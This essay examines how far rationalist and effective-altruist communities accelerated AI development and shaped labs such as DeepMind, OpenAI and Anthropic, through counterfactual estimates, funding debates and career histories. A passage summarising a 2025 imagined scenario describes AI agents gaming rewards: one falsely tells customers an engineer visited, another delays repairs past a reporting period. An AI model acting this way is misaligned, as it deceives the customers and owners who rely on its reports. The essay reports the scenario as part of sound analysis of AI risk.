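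The communities' influence is easiest to see in how companies talk, especially when they warn that their own products could end humanity. Liang and Zuckerberg want to build very powerful AI and seldom talk this way. But they started from OpenAI's example, so their cases don't show how the first company to succeed would have talked if its founders had never read Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Google provides better evidence on that question. In 2018, when it already had the transformer but before GPT-3 existed, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called AI more profound than electricity or fire. Two years later, when Google explained why it was keeping Meena private, it mentioned bias and safety but not extinction.

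## How much sooner, or how differently, did AI develop because of these communities?

Guesses about how much sooner AI arrived because of rationalists and effective altruists range from a few days to more than a decade. Most come from members of these communities, who offered them in forum comments with a few sentences of reasoning. The numbers differ so much partly because people imagine removing different things from history.

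| Whose guess | What is missing from the imagined world | How far behind that world is |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | His own work on RLHF and early language models | a few days |
| Christiano, 2023 | ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka, 2023 | ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A LessWrong commenter, 2023 | Anthropic | 3 to 5 months |
| A LessWrong commenter, 2025 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | 6 to 12 months |
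| Greenblatt, 2023 | Effective altruists working at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years |
| A commenter on the Lightcone closure, 2023 | The communities' influence on the labs | under 4 years |
| Another commenter there | The same | about 5 years |

The guess about Anthropic shows how loose these figures can be. The commenter was thinking of the company's previous nine months, when it had pushed rivals to add features such as letting a chatbot read very long documents. But gaining three to five months in nine would mean that one new company had sped up the whole field by a third to a half.

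### The Lightcone statement

The best-known claim of a large effect comes from a message Oliver Habryka sent in January 2023 to the users of the office he was closing. He wrote that the communities seemed to have had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that AGI would arrive much sooner because of them, but he gave no number.

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* includes a list from October 2022 that gives some of Habryka's reasoning. He thought that talking about the dangers of AGI had mostly made people excited about it, and that people who learned of the risk tended to join the race. He also observed that people worried about AGI had made a large share of the progress towards it, and inferred that thinking about AGI all day makes someone better at building it. He considered another explanation, close to the common-origin one, that the communities attract people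 who are unusually intelligent or open to strange ideas and who would have done well in AI anyway. He called this "somewhat less likely" but didn't say why.

A commenter asked how large "quite large" was, and had the impression from an earlier conversation that Habryka meant more than a decade, not 6 to 48 months. Habryka answered that an average of ten years seemed extreme, and that he would give perhaps a 3% chance to a speed-up of more than a decade. His statement could still mean a speed-up of one year or of eight.

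The commenter tried to work out how the communities could have had such an effect. The communities helped start companies that aimed at AGI rather than narrow products. Those companies made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models, which would otherwise have looked like science fiction. Their spending then created demand for better chips and methods sooner than ordinary business would have.

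The commenter accepted most of this but thought the communities had affected when the race started much more than when it would end. Demand from video games would have kept making graphics chips faster whether or not anyone believed in AGI. As the chips got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try a large model, until somebody got a striking result and investors noticed. Researchers would have started later but with much better hardware, so they could have repeated the early steps quickly. Even if the communities had given AGI research a ten-year head start, the commenter expected that AGI would have arrived less than four years later without them.

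This argument assumes that progress came mostly from computing power and trial and error. If it depended on a long series of ideas, each building on the last, a late start would be harder to make up for. Much of the improvement in language models since the transformer came from making them bigger, which supports the commenter's argument. But some steps took time regardless of hardware. For example, five years passed between the first RLHF experiments and ChatGPT.

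Someone who had helped revive LessWrong in the late 2010s was surprised that anyone thought the communities had sped up AI by as little as five years. They had assumed people meant 10 to 40. Someone replied by asking how it could be more, since computing would become cheap enough within a decade for somebody to try what the labs were doing. That seems right, and Google's unreleased chatbots suggest the gap was much shorter than a decade. Another commenter listed people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hinton, Sutskever, Bengio and Hassabis.

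The communities' influence also varied a lot between labs. One reader agreed that they had been essential to Anthropic but wanted more evidence about OpenAI, because the claim that important people met at effective-altruist events is much weaker than the claim that OpenAI would not exist without effective altruism.

### An imagined history without believers in AGI

In October 2025 a LessWrong essay described a world in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, Hinton never worried, and nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. In that world, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Its author admitted that the story was not evidence, and wrote it to challenge the assumption that without these people AI would have developed the same way, only more slowly.

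The story runs as follows:

- Before 2020, AlexNet and the transformer still appear, but companies take years longer to buy large numbers of chips. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research, and nobody talks about general intelligence.
- In 2021, cloud companies quietly start selling language models a little better than GPT-2. They see no reason to pay people to rate the answers, so the models are crude.
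- In 2023, businesses use the models for customer support and sales, while hobbyists experiment with small free ones. The hobbyists discover that larger models work much better but can't afford to go far.
- In 2025, the big companies copy the hobbyists, and models reach the computing power of GPT-3.5. Software agents start reading mail and filling in forms.
- In 2026, models are as big as GPT-4 but cost only millions of dollars to train, instead of a hundred million.
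- In 2027, companies spend billions on much larger models and use them internally. Outsiders think progress has stalled.
- By 2028, AI runs so much of the economy that people may already have lost control of it.

GPT-3.5 appeared in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the imagined world is about three years behind at both points. By the end, it is only about a year behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people around the end of 2027. The author therefore agrees with the Lightcone commenter that the gap would shrink, and adds that the final rush would be more dangerous because nobody had prepared for it.

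Some of this catching up depends on a convenient accident that has little to do with whether anyone believes in AGI. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, production trouble during the pandemic and pressure from European regulators lead it to license its technology to several chipmakers, so chips are plentiful when companies finally want them. The story also assumes a steep fall in training costs. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would still cost about $35 million in 2026. Without the licences and the steep fall in costs, the imagined world would probably stay further behind.

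The story also removes much more than the rationalists. Shane Legg got his forecast of AGI from Kurzweil, and Greg Brockman got his ambition from Turing, so a world where nobody believes in AGI also lacks the older technical culture. If that world is three years behind ours, a world that lacked only Yudkowsky's circle should be less than three years behind.

A commenter made a similar point in reply, guessing that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacements, AI in 2025 would have been only six months to a year behind. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in introductory philosophy courses, and the chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event. The commenter compared Yudkowsky's introductions to a catalyst, which speeds up a reaction that would happen anyway. Many people were looking for similar opportunities, so other founders and investors would have found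 each other, perhaps a bit later or with slightly worse results.

The author objected that this treats technology as predetermined, and asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, given their aims, would have concentrated on language models. The author also cited solar power, which companies largely neglected in the 1970s and 1980s although the technology existed. But solar panels then cost too much to compete with other sources of electricity, whereas in the author's own story language models make money from 2021 onwards, which gives companies an ordinary reason to try bigger ones. The solar example does show that investors can neglect a technology for decades, which is a fair description of neural networks before 2012.

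Another reader raised a problem with every estimate of this kind. To know how replaceable Yudkowsky was, we would have to count the people who could have worked out the risks of AI without him. But almost anyone capable of that has by now come across his arguments, so independent cases are hard to find. The older writers Luke Muehlhauser collected partly avoid this problem because they wrote before Yudkowsky did.

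### Did the warnings create the labs?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who feared superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI and other labs by spending years persuading others that it was achievable and enormously powerful. He thinks they are repeating the mistake with Western governments, which may also conclude that they should get superintelligence first.

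On this account, the communities affected AI development mainly by spreading a belief, and the introductions and money were secondary. This helps explain why a movement with little money could have had a large influence, and it fits the reasoning in Altman's first email to Musk.

The belief also had other sources, which weakens the argument. Altman could have learned from Kurzweil, or from Google's purchase of DeepMind, that serious people expected powerful AI. Landau-Taylor's evidence about money is also weaker than it looks. He writes that DeepMind relied on rationalists for its early funding, but while "rationalist" fairly describes Jaan Tallinn, it doesn't obviously describe Peter Thiel, whose money mattered more.

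LessWrong readers who discussed *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* criticized it harshly. One who respected its author, Landau-Taylor, called the section on forecasting among the worst things he had written. In that section, Landau-Taylor argues that nobody has firm grounds for predicting when a breakthrough will come. His account of how OpenAI started could be right even if that argument is wrong.

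Yudkowsky largely accepts the facts behind this criticism. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his co-author, Nate Soares, write that MIRI had some effects they now regard with "ambivalence or regret". They remember MIRI introducing Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference, and they take responsibility for it. They also quote Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky, but only as something he "once claimed", which leaves open whether Altman was right about OpenAI.

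They don't estimate how much sooner AI arrived as a result. Yudkowsky has expressed a much stronger opinion about other people's responsibility, once writing on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nothing else its founders had done mattered in comparison. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that if OpenAI was that harmful, even a small part in making AI safety popular among its founders could outweigh all the good the movement has done. Yudkowsky might answer that the founders made their own choices, but that concerns blame, and his writing could still have been a cause of those choices.

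A 2025 *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished as *DoomsdAI*, gives a little evidence of his effect on individual careers. *DoomsdAI* reports that its author routinely met employees of top AI companies who admitted that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had inspired their choice of work. Some of Yudkowsky's young readers took jobs at OpenAI and Google, and the author thought nothing they did there had slowed AI down.

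Others have accused effective altruists of slowing AI down. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, an opinion piece in The Information, apparently by the OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, argued that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone. Khosla had money at stake. Altman was back within five days, so the delay must have been tiny. But the directors could have damaged OpenAI more than they did. If the staff had carried out their threat to move to Microsoft, the communities might now be known for destroying the leading lab, though the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft.

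### Was it a mistake to fund OpenAI?

In 2023, Remmelt asked on a forum what the safety community's funding of AI labs had led to, which started a direct disagreement about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, because the board seat and the relationship had led OpenAI to put more emphasis on alignment. He thought the money hardly mattered, since the sum was small for that much influence.

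Another member objected that Greenblatt had left out the most important possible harm. This member argued that Microsoft and Google were now openly racing, and that contributing even, say, 0.001% to that race could outweigh everything else. A third replied that speeding up AI by 0.001% in exchange for 5% more attention to alignment would be an amazingly good trade.

If AGI was ten years away, 0.001% would be less than an hour. The objector then suggested that a speed-up of 0.1%, or about four days in ten years, might do more harm than a 5% gain in attention did good, but was so unsure that a decent argument could reverse this opinion. The two sides roughly agreed on the size of the speed-up but disagreed about how much a company's attention to safety is worth, which nobody could measure.

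Greenblatt guessed that effective altruists working at OpenAI had brought AGI forward by six months to three years, which he noted was more than most people he talked to believed. He didn't think most of them were there because of the grant. If the grant accounted for 1% of their effect, for example, it would have brought AGI forward by about two to eleven days.

Karnofsky, who took the board seat, cautiously defended it when Dwarkesh Patel asked. He agreed that faster progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI was probably much more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He said it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had done harm.

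In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over the next four years, which seemed to prove Greenblatt right. One forum member concluded that the grant had been worthwhile. Another pointed out that the computing power used for training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have about 311 times as much by 2027, and a fifth of its 2023 computing power would be less than 0.1% of the total. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the promised computing power.

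The influence from the board seat didn't last either. On 18 November 2023, the day after the board dismissed Altman, a forum member still considered the grant a good bet but worried that Altman might return and remove the safety-minded directors, which happened within days. Greenblatt could reasonably have defended the grant in the summer of 2023, but by the end of 2024 its two clearest benefits, the board seat and the alignment team, were gone. The grant may still have encouraged people to join OpenAI who later did useful work elsewhere.

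### How much the answer depends on assumptions

We can estimate one lab's effect by multiplying the chance that it would not have existed without the communities by the delay its absence would have caused. This example uses invented but defensible low and high values for each lab.

| | Chance that the lab would not exist | Delay without it | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, low | 30% | 3 months | 0.9 months |
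| DeepMind, high | 80% | 24 months | 19.2 months |
| OpenAI, low | 10% | 6 months | 0.6 months |
| OpenAI, high | 60% | 36 months | 21.6 months |
| Anthropic, low | 50% | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| Anthropic, high | 90% | 6 months | 5.4 months |

The low values add up to two months, and the high values to almost four years. Two people could agree on every documented event in the labs' history and still differ by this much.

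For DeepMind, the high value for the chance is less than three times the low one, but the high value for the delay is eight times the low one. Letters, interviews and financial records are much more useful for judging whether Hassabis would have found another investor than for judging what Google would have done without DeepMind. More research into the foundings would therefore narrow the estimates less than one might hope.

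The three labs' effects also can't be added together, because DeepMind helped provoke the founding of OpenAI. Suppose DeepMind's own research brought AI forward by 3 months and OpenAI's by 12, and that nobody would have started OpenAI without DeepMind. Removing DeepMind would then delay AI by 15 months, because OpenAI would disappear too, and removing only OpenAI would delay it by 12. These delays add up to 27 months, but removing both labs would delay AI by only 15.

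Labs can also replace each other, which causes the opposite error. If either DeepMind or OpenAI would have done most of the other's work, losing either one might delay AI by 3 months, and losing both by 24. Adding the two separate delays gives only 6 months.

A correct estimate has to consider every combination of missing labs:

expected delay = sum over all S of P(S) × D(S),

where S is a set of labs that might be missing, P(S) is the chance that exactly those labs would be missing, and D(S) is the delay that would result. In the case where two labs can replace each other, suppose each has a 50% chance of being missing. If the chances are independent, there is a 25% chance of losing only the first, 25% of losing only the second and 25% of losing both. The expected delay is 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 24, or 7.5 months. If both labs depended on the same event, so that they always disappear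 together, it is 0.5 × 24, or 12 months. Multiplying and adding for each lab separately gives only 3 months.

The length of all these delays depends on what companies with few ties to the communities would have done. If Google would have released a chatbot by 2023 or 2024 anyway, even losing all three labs could not have delayed chatbots by five years. Losing the labs might have delayed larger models longer than that if Google had seen no reason to spend so much on them. An overall effect of several months to two or three years seems to fit best with what other companies were doing. Estimates of a few days are believable for one person's work, but not for everything these communities did unless the labs were almost completely replaceable.

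### Would other people have built AI with less concern for safety?

Even if the communities had little effect on when AI arrived, they could have affected who built it and what precautions those people took. The Lightcone commenter thought that a world without them would be even less concerned with safety, and wasn't sure it was worse to have AI a few years sooner if several leading labs at least claimed to care. Another LessWrong user had expected AGI to come from finance or from a company like Microsoft or Facebook, and considered the leadership of DeepMind and OpenAI a clear improvement that Yudkowsky had helped bring about.

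People at the labs were concerned about safety from the start. Sebastian Mallaby told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that Legg and Hassabis met at a safety lecture. Mallaby also said he was stunned by how often the people building AI had begun by worrying about it. If Yudkowsky's institute contributed to Legg's worry, DeepMind's founders might have paid less attention to the danger without it.

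The October 2025 story plausibly depicts the precautions that companies would have taken anyway. An AI agent rewarded for closing complaints tells telephone customers that an engineer has already visited them, so the company apologises and adds more monitoring. A warehouse agent delays repairs until just after a reporting period ends. This loses the owners money, so they fund research into better ways of setting goals. Regulators demand human review where something has already gone wrong. Nobody asks what would happen if the systems became much more capable, because each failure looks like an ordinary product fault.

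Companies without strong ties to the communities have taken precautions of this kind, as Google did when it trained LaMDA to discard unsafe replies. But precautions against a superintelligence cost money before anything has gone wrong, so a company has less commercial reason to take them. Whether it does is more likely to depend on what its founders and staff believe.

Some career histories suggest that people who work on AI safety would have been hard to replace. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* includes an account by Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. He read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at 14, joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge and still expected to go into finance. After a call with 80,000 Hours, he turned down a trading firm and spent a year on safety internships, which led to a job at Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy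 of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He later founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and says it would not exist without MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers.

The grantmaker who collected these accounts picked people whose work she admired, so the accounts don't show how common such careers are. But Nanda's case is informative because his alternative was finance. Without the communities, he would have worked at a trading firm instead of doing safety research at a lab, with no obvious effect on how fast AI improved. Most MATS alumni in one analysis had also gone into safety work: 49% were working on alignment or on controlling AI at an organisation, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working to make AI more capable. But safety work is hard to separate from work that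 makes AI more capable, as the history of RLHF shows.

In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a world where oil companies and environmental campaigners belong to one friendly community, go to the same parties and move between each other's organisations. He thinks the line between AI safety and AI development is similarly blurry, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. This closeness gives safety researchers access to the newest models, but it also gives the labs talented staff and a better reputation.

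Habryka doubted that much of the resulting research was really about safety. He guessed that about 70% of the field's money and full-time staff went into making alignment look like a legitimate subject, and 30% into solving it. A member of DeepMind's alignment team disagreed, estimating that his team and a related one spent about 10% of their effort on legitimacy, or 20% during one project. Habryka replied that his impression had come partly from conversations with this same person. If two well-informed people can disagree this much about what a safety team does, counting safety teams is a poor way to measure how careful a lab is.

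Public warnings would probably have come later without the communities. Hinton became alarmed because language models had improved so much. If those models had arrived three years later, he might have spoken out in about 2026, and without the communities he would have found far fewer people already working on the problem. The person who helped revive LessWrong guessed that without its users there would have been about a hundredth as much direct work on the danger, and would not have traded the site's whole history for five more years.

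Another LessWrong user claims that Yudkowsky and his early colleagues also made people in the field reason more carefully, and that some other movement would have attracted clever people and then wasted their efforts. A reply points out that people in subcultures commonly believe this kind of thing about their own group, so members should discount it.

The companies' unusual structures are less likely to have appeared without these communities. Ordinary engineers starting an AI company would have had little reason to put a nonprofit in charge of it, as OpenAI did, or to let a trust choose most of its directors, as Anthropic did. So far these structures have restrained the companies less than their founders promised. For example, Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive days after its board fired him.

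People without such worries might also have raced less. Google was in no hurry before ChatGPT, and OpenAI's founders chose to compete with it because they feared what it might do with AGI. Without the communities, fewer labs might have competed to build AGI, but each would have been less prepared for the danger.

In 2026 LessWrong users argued about how to weigh these effects. One said that anyone who counts the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as a result of the movement's recruiting should probably conclude that the recruiting has done more harm than good. A reply, apparently by Habryka, argued that if the movement is responsible for the labs, it is also responsible for the existence of a group known for having worried about AI for years, whom others can consult about what to do. He thought this benefit might outweigh the harm from the acceleration. His view was more favourable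 than in 2023, although he still considered some of the recruiting very harmful.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the labs' differences in character matter much. In the profile that DT Next republished, he called OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but said, "None of this makes a difference". He believes that any company that builds a superintelligence with current methods will kill everyone, however good its intentions. Someone who thinks careful developers could succeed has much more reason to care who builds one first.
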